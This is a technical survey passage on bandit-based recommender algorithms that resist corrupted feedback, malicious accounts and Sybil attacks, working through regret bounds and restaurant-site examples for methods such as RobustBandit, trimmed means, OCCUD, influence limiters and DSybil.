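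RobustBandit is designed for an unknown C and has two layers. The upper layer is Exp3, whose arms are guesses at the budget C: 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on. The lower layer runs LinUCB with the bonus that fits the current guess and restarts it after a set number of rounds. Exp3 uses the rewards LinUCB collects to evaluate the guess. The main term of the regret bound is √d × (C + 1) × T^(3/4).

For d = 10 and a million rounds, that term is 100,000 with no attack and reaches a million at C = 9, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. An attacker can reach that level very quickly. The false profile that made the restaurant site show E to an infected lunch-goer moved his context by about 0.46. If the profile is part of the feature vectors of ten listings, the change counts ten times, and two such visits push C past 9. Ding and colleagues report that RobustBandit did better than standard algorithms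 in their experiments. But both the nested-bandit attack on contexts and the item-swapping attack seriously damaged its performance in later tests, and its guarantee does not rule out such damage.

### Rewards with extreme values

A restaurant site might learn from the value of each booking instead of clicks. Most bookings are for two people, but a few are for weddings. Such rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but still more common than the usual statistical assumptions allow. The learner therefore has trouble telling a forged booking from a real one that is unusually large.

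*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) treats both problems together. Its algorithm uses the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small prediction error but only in proportion to a large one, so one enormous reward has limited influence. It also scales down the error of records with unfamiliar contexts, much as the weighted algorithm does. An earlier method for the combined problem re-solved an optimisation over all past records in every round, while this one does the same amount of work per round however long the log is.

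How much extreme rewards raise the regret bound depends on a number ε between 0 and 1. The guarantee assumes that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite, so a smaller ε allows more extreme rewards. At ε = 1 the bound is d√T + dC, which is 10,000 + 10C with ten features and a million rounds. At ε = 0.5 it becomes 100,000 + 100C, so each unit of corruption adds ten times as much. Tani and Futami also claim regret that grows more slowly than T when neither C nor the size of the noise is known. The limit of He and colleagues still applies to any such claim, because the claim must also hold for problems with ordinary noise. Corruption must therefore stay below the order of R/d.

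### Checking a few rewards

All these guarantees fail once corruption is large enough, because the learner has only its records to learn from. Rangi and colleagues also let the learner pay, in any round, to see the verified reward, the one the visitor really gave.

The simplest algorithm from Rangi and colleagues, Secure-ETC, begins by exploring and verifies every reward until it has identified the best arm with an error probability of 1/T. It then shows this arm in every round and ignores the rewards, so an attacker can no longer influence its choices. The expected regret is of order log T however much the attacker alters the rewards. The number of checks is also of order log T, and they prove that no algorithm can restore such low regret with fewer. A variant called Secure-UCB spreads the checks over time instead of doing them all at the start.

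The number of checks grows slowly with T but can still be large, because each weaker arm needs about log T divided by the square of its gap. Over a million visits, the restaurant site needs about 213,000 checks before constant factors, or about one visit in five. Nearly two thirds of these checks are needed to distinguish the best listing from the second best. An operator who would accept either listing would need only roughly 75,000 checks and would risk losing at most 10,000 clicks over the same million visits.

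If the learner can make only B checks and the attacker has no limit, regret on the hardest problems is at least of order T√(K/B). For ten arms and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 with 10,000 checks and 10,000 with 100,000 checks. If the attacker also has a limited budget C, checks help mainly when C is large. Against a weak adversary, Rangi and colleagues obtain regret that grows with the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring factors that depend on K. In the same example, T/√B is 10,000 with 10,000 checks, so the checks are unnecessary if C is below 10,000. For a strong adversary, they sketch a similar result when C is known and leave the unknown case open.

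Verified rewards are hard to obtain on a real site. Rangi and colleagues suggest a secure channel or an audit, but a secure channel would still carry false clicks from infected devices. Payment records can't show the purchases that malware prevented, and a restaurant owner can pay for bookings at her own restaurant. The restaurants' own reports can't serve as a check, because every restaurant has an interest in the result.

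Fake accounts cause a deeper problem because the theory assumes that every false reward replaced a true one that can be recovered. A fake account has no real visitor whose opinion the site could ask for, so an audit can only show that the record should be thrown away. Rangi and colleagues leave a related case for future work, in which a check shows whether a reward is false but not what it should have been.

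The closest practical equivalent is probably a panel of visitors whom the site has recruited and vetted itself, and whose devices it has some reason to trust. A panel of 5,000 people would supply the 213,000 checks in about 43 visits each. The site would learn only from the panel and show the result to everyone else. This protects it from outsiders' false clicks, but the panel has to resemble the other visitors, with enough members of every kind if tastes differ by context. The site would also have to repeat the process whenever restaurants open, close or change their menus, because Secure-ETC stops learning once it has made its choice.

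## Regret guarantees when some users are malicious

A corruption budget covers a fixed total C of false feedback, but malicious accounts can keep sending it for as long as the site runs. If a share α of accounts is malicious and as active as the rest, C is αT after T rounds. A regret bound with a term of order dC then grows linearly in T, so it no longer shows that the algorithm is no-regret.

However, an attacker who only controls accounts is weaker than one limited only by a corruption budget. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022) point out in *Coordinated Attacks against Contextual Bandits* that such an attacker cannot change honest users' rewards, and that every record is tied to an account. The site can therefore compare accounts, even though it does not know which ones are malicious.

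Suppose 5% of accounts are malicious, and they always click restaurant B and never click café A. Honest users click A 10% of the time and B 9% of the time. A learner that ignores account names records a click rate of 9.5% for A and about 13.6% for B, so it settles on B.

### Trimmed averages

Kwon and colleagues randomly split user accounts into one group per item. Everyone in a group sees that group's item, and the site computes each account's click rate. The site then takes a trimmed mean, discarding the highest and lowest rates and averaging the rest. Each account counts once, however many clicks it sends, and the random split keeps the attacker from concentrating her accounts in one item's group.

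In the example, the site drops the 5% of accounts with the lowest rates and the 5% with the highest. This removes the malicious accounts, whose rates are 0% for A and 100% for B, but it also removes as many honest accounts at the opposite end, which skews the average. The table shows the result after few and after many visits.

| Visits per account | Trimmed rate for A | Trimmed rate for B |
|---|---|---|
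| 10 | 8.7% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.9% | 9.1% |

After ten visits, honest click rates range from 0% to 30% or more, so dropping one end changes the mean a lot and the worse listing wins. After 1,000 visits, most honest rates lie within a percentage point of the true rate, and A wins. The malicious accounts could not do more damage with subtler reports, because lowering an account's rate never raises a trimmed mean.

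The scatter of honest accounts shrinks as 1/√n after n visits each, and the error of the trimmed mean is of order √(α/n). The site therefore needs about α/ε² visits per account to get within ε of the true rate. With S equally common contexts, it has to repeat the procedure for each one, which takes αS/ε² visits per account.

### More contexts than items

A site with many contexts needs another method, because a user rarely returns in the same context. With S = 1,000 contexts and A = 20 items, for example, each user has a table of 20,000 context-item combinations. Even after 10,000 visits by one user, more than half of that user's table is empty and most of the other cells hold a single record, so the site cannot usefully compare accounts cell by cell.

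Kwon and colleagues instead show random items to everyone and treat each user's whole table as one point in a space with 20,000 dimensions. They then apply a robust estimator of the centre of those points. Roughly, estimators of this kind look for directions in which the points spread further than honest noise would allow, and give less weight to the accounts responsible. The number of visits per account falls to about αA/ε². A site can choose whichever of the two methods is cheaper, so it needs about

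min(S, A) × α/ε²

visits per account to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. Kwon and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about min(S, A) × α²/ε², unless the number of users is enormous. The next table works this out for α = 5% and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method or limit | Formula | Visits per account |
|---|---|---|
| Learn each user separately | SA/ε² | 200,000,000 |
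| Trimmed mean for each context | αS/ε² | 500,000 |
| Robust estimate of the whole table | αA/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | αA × α/ε² | 500 |

The robust estimate also requires about SA × log(SA)/α accounts, which is four million here. If all of them were honest, the site could pool their records and would need only 50 visits from each, according to the formula Kwon and colleagues give for L honest users, SA/(Lε²). Having some malicious accounts therefore raises the number of visits needed from each account at least tenfold, even for the best possible algorithm.

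Real contexts are rarely equally common, which helps. If the popularity of the jth most common context falls at least as fast as 1/j², the factor min(S, A) disappears up to logarithmic factors, and the 10,000 visits drop to about 500. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues uses trimmed means for the 20 most common contexts and the robust estimate for the rest.

### How a few accounts can hide the best item

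The lower bound comes from comparing two hypothetical sites that look alike. On one, every user clicks every item with probability 0.5. On the other, honest users click the best item with probability 0.51, and the malicious accounts try to hide this difference.

Suppose every account has seen the best item 25 times. An honest user clicks it 12.75 times on average, against 12.5 on the first site. To lower the overall average to 12.5, the malicious 5% have to click it 7.75 times on average. Plenty of honest users click only 7 or 8 times out of 25, so the malicious accounts do not stand out. After 2,500 showings per account, the malicious accounts would have to average 775 clicks, while hardly any honest user would have fewer than 1,175. The malicious accounts would then form a separate cluster, which any trimming would remove.

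The crossover comes at around α²/ε² showings of the best item, which is 25 here. A site that does not yet know the best item picks it by chance about once in 20 visits, so 25 showings take about 500 visits. In the full proof, the malicious accounts reproduce the whole distribution of click counts, not just the average, so the exact threshold is lower by constant and logarithmic factors.

Kwon and colleagues could not close the gap between 500 and 10,000. They attribute it to the noise, because the lower bound uses yes-or-no rewards while the method must also handle rewards that are occasionally very large. An estimator designed for clicks might therefore do better.

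### A good policy at the end

These figures measure how soon the site can find a good policy, but not how much it loses before then. With 1,000 contexts, the site recommends random items while it learns, making 10,000 random recommendations to each of four million accounts, or 40 billion in all.

Kwon and colleagues note that when there are no more contexts than items, the site can keep regret low by dropping poor items as evidence comes in. This isn't safe with more contexts, because the robust estimate is accurate over the table as a whole but may be far off in a single cell, so the site might drop the best item for some context. They suggest letting about 1/√S of users explore, or 3% in the example, while everyone else gets the best policy found so far. This needs even more users, and those who explore would get much worse recommendations than the rest. Kwon and colleagues leave open whether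 an algorithm can give every user low regret.

The method's tests used only synthetic data. With ten contexts, ten items, 20% malicious accounts and 30 visits per user, the method found better policies than learning each user separately or pooling all users with no protection. In another test, a small share of malicious accounts defeated an algorithm built for a corruption budget, as the growth of C with T would suggest.

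### Where the assumptions fail

The estimators work only if α is below one third. The operator also has to supply a value for α, because α determines how much the estimators trim. If she guesses too low, some malicious accounts remain after trimming, and if she guesses too high, she discards honest opinions.

The analysis also assumes that all accounts are about equally active, but on most sites some people visit daily and others once a year. The site then has to wait for its least active user, and even someone who visits five times a day takes five and a half years to make 10,000 visits. The operator could choose to learn from only the active accounts, but attackers can easily keep their accounts active. Suppose 5% of accounts are malicious and all of them pass the activity test, while only one in ten honest accounts does. Malicious accounts then make up 34% of those that remain, which is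 over the limit.

Honest users must also have the same tastes once the context is known. Kwon and colleagues allow small differences. If no policy is worth much more to one honest user than to another, the site can learn a common policy first and then adjust it for each person. Larger differences are a problem because the definition of an adversarial user includes anyone with unusual preferences, whatever their motive.

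Suppose 4% of the diners on a restaurant site are vegans. They click on a vegan café in half of their visits, while other diners click on it in 2% of theirs. In the group that tests the café, the vegans have the highest click rates, so trimming the highest and lowest 5% of users removes all of them. The site then estimates the café's click rate at slightly under 2%, although the true average is almost 4%. Accounts that the café's owner had paid to click would produce the same records. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish an honest minority from an attack, and its guarantee covers only the majority.

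The site could make "vegan" part of the context, so that it compares vegans with one another. But accounts can claim any context. If the site has 100,000 accounts, of which 4,000 belong to vegans and 2,000 are malicious, the attacker can have all 2,000 claim to be vegan. The malicious share is 2% on the whole site but one third among self-declared vegans, and at one third the guarantee no longer holds. Because the guarantee depends on the malicious share within each group, an attacker needs fewer accounts to break it for a small group.

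### Learning the groups and flagging the liars

A site can also try to group similar users by their behaviour. *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a search for malicious users while the system is running. Its learner, RCLUB-WCU, starts with all users linked to one another. It estimates a set of weights for each user and cuts the link between two users when their weights differ by more than noise and corruption could explain. Users who are still connected, directly or through others, form a group.

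When a user arrives, the algorithm pools the records of everyone in the user's group and shows the item with the highest UCB index. Its estimates use the weighting of He and colleagues, which limits the influence of records with unfamiliar contexts. A second algorithm, OCCUD, makes an unweighted estimate from each user's own records and compares it with the weighted estimate for the group. If the two differ too much, it flags the user as corrupted.

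For m groups, d features and a total change to the rewards of C, the two main terms of the regret bound, ignoring logarithms, are

d√(mT) + mdC

A further term accounts for the time spent sorting users into groups, and it grows with the number of users and with C. With ten features, ten groups and a million rounds, d√(mT) is about 32,000. Without grouping, learning 1,000 users separately would raise this to about 316,000. The corruption term in this example is 100C, which reaches 100,000 at C = 1,000. Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound of d√(mT) + dC.

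Because the bound depends on C, it still fails when a fixed share of accounts always lie. Wang and colleagues assume that malicious users behave normally on most visits to avoid detection, and falsify only a limited amount in total. An operator who does not know C can set the tolerance to √T, as in the single-user case.

Grouping users gives honest minorities some protection. Vegans with enough records would form their own group, and the site would compare each of them with other vegans. Fake accounts that always praised the same restaurant might also form a group, but the site would then recommend the restaurant mainly to them. The dangerous accounts imitate a real group and lie occasionally. Kwon and colleagues also object that malicious users can behave in so many ways that they create a huge number of groups, while grouping methods need the number to be small.

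Wang and colleagues ran tests of one million rounds. Corrupted users reversed their feedback in the first 20,000 rounds and were honest afterwards. The table gives the AUC of OCCUD. This is the chance that OCCUD ranks a random corrupted user as more suspicious than a random normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Data | Users | Corrupted | AUC after 200,000 rounds | AUC after 1,000,000 rounds |
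|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.855 |
| MovieLens | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.840 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.628 |

RCLUB-WCU also had lower regret than the six algorithms that Wang and colleagues compared it with, although its lead was smaller on the Amazon data, which had the fewest corrupted users.

OCCUD was slow to detect malicious users. After 200,000 rounds, when each synthetic user had made about 200 visits, it was only somewhat better than guessing. Its later improvement is a little surprising, because the users had stopped lying long before and honest feedback kept diluting the false records. Perhaps the estimates became more precise faster than the effect of those records faded.

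The tests also provide less evidence about real fraud than the dataset names suggest. The Yelp data came with labels for corrupted users, while Wang and colleagues labeled Amazon users as corrupted if fewer than 20% of voters had found their reviews helpful. In both cases, the labels determined which users would reverse their feedback in the simulation, so the false feedback itself was artificial.

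On a large site, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would flag many honest accounts. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accounts are malicious, and the suspicion scores of malicious and honest accounts follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that caught 500 of the 1,000 malicious accounts would also flag about 7,000 honest ones. The site could reasonably give all the flagged accounts less weight or ask them for more proof of identity, but not close them.

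Wang and colleagues prove that OCCUD is very unlikely to flag an honest user once it has sorted the users correctly, but not that it catches every corrupted user. The threshold used in the proof is also very high. In a typical setting with 50 features, about 1,000 visits per user and a ridge penalty of 1, the estimates must be at least 2.9 apart for a user to be flagged, yet even two users with exactly opposite tastes are at most 2 apart in that model. The proven rule would therefore flag hardly anyone in a test of this size, and the AUC figures presumably come from ranking users by the gap.

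### Work since 2025

Progress on detection has been limited. Wang's thesis, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making* (2025), explains that a bot-detection problem at Adobe Research prompted the 2023 work. It still describes detecting malicious users in a running system as an open area. *Anomaly Detection in Networked Bandits* (2025) describes finding outliers from users' choices during interaction as less explored than other kinds of anomaly detection.

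*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) bounds regret, not just the quality of the final policy, for a related problem. Several learners face the same arms and share what they find with their neighbours, but some are Byzantine and may send anything. Honest learners normally gain from sharing the work of exploring with their neighbours, and the paper's algorithm, DeMABAR, keeps nearly all of that gain despite the Byzantine learners. The guarantee would suit a recommender that ran partly on users' own devices better than one in which a central server chooses for everyone.

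### When accounts are cheap

Any guarantee stated in terms of α, the fraction of users who are malicious, assumes that the attacker cannot choose α. In a Sybil attack, she can raise α by creating fake accounts. On a site with 10,000 honest users, 5,000 fake accounts bring α to one third, and the guarantee of Kwon and colleagues no longer holds.

Much smaller attacks can work where users choose what to rate, because few honest users vote on any one item. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil* (2009), put the average at perhaps 1% or 0.1%. On a site with ten million users, 0.1% is 10,000 honest votes, so an attacker with slightly more than 10,000 accounts, only about 0.1% of the total, can outvote them.

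An alternative is to give new accounts almost no influence and let them earn it. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) does this with an algorithm called the influence limiter. For each person who receives recommendations, the algorithm keeps a credit for every other account, starting at c/n. When an account rates an item, the algorithm limits how far the rating can change the prediction for that person, so that if the rating proves wrong, the added error is no more than the account's credit. Once the person has rated the item, the account's credit rises by any error its rating removed or falls by any error it added.

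The total harm an account does can therefore never exceed the good it has done by more than c/n, so an attacker with n accounts can cause net damage of at most c, whatever share of the site's users those accounts make up. She can gain influence with helpful ratings and then use it for a false one, but the extra harm this allows is no greater than the good the helpful ratings did. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

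Resnick and Sami measure only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might also enter ratings that do no harm at first but distort the system's predictions after later ratings arrive. Their guarantee does not cover this attack. They consider it a more serious threat in recommenders than in the prediction markets from which the idea comes, because the attacker often knows how the recommender computes its predictions.

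### DSybil

DSybil applies the same principle to sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they liked. It treats each story as either good or bad for a particular reader and receives her feedback only on stories she reads. This makes recommendation a form of bandit problem in which the other users are advisers who vote on only some stories.

Every voter starts with zero trust. If the combined trust of a story's voters reaches a threshold, here 1, DSybil recommends that story. If no story reaches the threshold, it picks one at random. It then updates the voters' trust according to what happened:

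- If the reader disliked the story, DSybil halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.
- If she liked a story picked at random, the voters with zero trust share a starting amount of 0.5, and DSybil then doubles the trust of all the story's voters.
- If she liked a story that had already reached the threshold, nothing changes.

The last rule stops fake accounts from earning trust by voting for stories that were bound to do well anyway.

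Suppose 1,000 fake accounts and one honest voter, whose tastes are similar to the reader's, all start with zero trust and vote for a good story. Each ends up with about 0.001 trust. The honest voter then needs about ten more doublings to reach the threshold alone. With a million fake accounts he would need about 20, so a thousandfold larger attack only doubles his wait. The number of bad recommendations therefore grows with log M, where M is the largest number of fake voters on any story. It also grows with D, the smallest number of like-minded voters who together cover most of the good stories.

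Yu and colleagues prove that the total number of bad recommendations is of order D log M and that no algorithm can improve on that order. If half of all stories are good for the reader and five like-minded voters cover 60% of those, their bound is about 730 bad recommendations with up to a million fake voters per story, and 1,200 with up to ten billion. They also evaluated the system on a year of Digg data, with 36,103 stories and an average of 1,239 honest votes per story. They report that with ten billion fake voters on each story, about 12% of recommendations would be bad, or 4% for a reader who had used the system for a month before the attack began.

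These methods work because they treat other people's feedback as advice and test it against the reader's own response. An attacker cannot falsify that response unless she controls the reader's device. But she could take over the device of a highly trusted voter and use up all the trust he had earned honestly. Old accounts on infected devices are therefore more valuable to her than thousands of new ones.

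Personal trust also suits honest minorities better than trimming does. Other vegans come to trust a vegan's votes more, and people who dislike his choices come to trust them less, so the site does not have to decide whether he is honest or malicious. Christiano's *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (2016) proves a general guarantee of this kind for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. But a minority has to be large enough to supply useful voters. With about 1,239 honest votes per story, a reader who shares her tastes with fewer than 1% of users would find at most a dozen such voters on an average story, and Yu and colleagues do not expect DSybil to help her much.

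### What honest newcomers lose

A system that limits the influence of new accounts has to ignore some good advice, because a new honest rater looks the same as a new fake account. Resnick and Sami show that their algorithm discards information of at most order log(n/c) from each honest rater, where n is the number of fake accounts and c is the total damage the operator accepts. With c = 1, this bound is twice as large for a million fake accounts as for a thousand. They prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of this order. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, a safe system has to ignore all raters.

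This result also applies to DSybil, because DSybil needs a limit, though a very loose one, on the number of fake voters per story. Yu and colleagues propose requiring every voter to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week once any story has more than about a billion votes. An attacker would then need roughly a million infected computers to cast ten billion votes on one story.

An attacker can also keep newcomers from earning trust. Yu and colleagues describe a choking attack, in which trusted fake accounts vote for the same good stories as honest newcomers. Those votes push the stories to the threshold, so nobody who votes for them gains trust. The attacker has to help readers find good stories to do this, but her competitors will have less trust later. The bound of order D log M already covers this attack.

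New readers are also at a disadvantage, because DSybil has to learn separately for each of them whom to trust. A worst case of 1,200 bad stories is tolerable for somebody who reads 20 a day, or 7,300 a year, but a bound that size is useless to somebody who picks a restaurant once a month and so makes only 12 visits a year. The site could pool the trust of similar readers, but then it would again have to work out which readers are similar and which are real.
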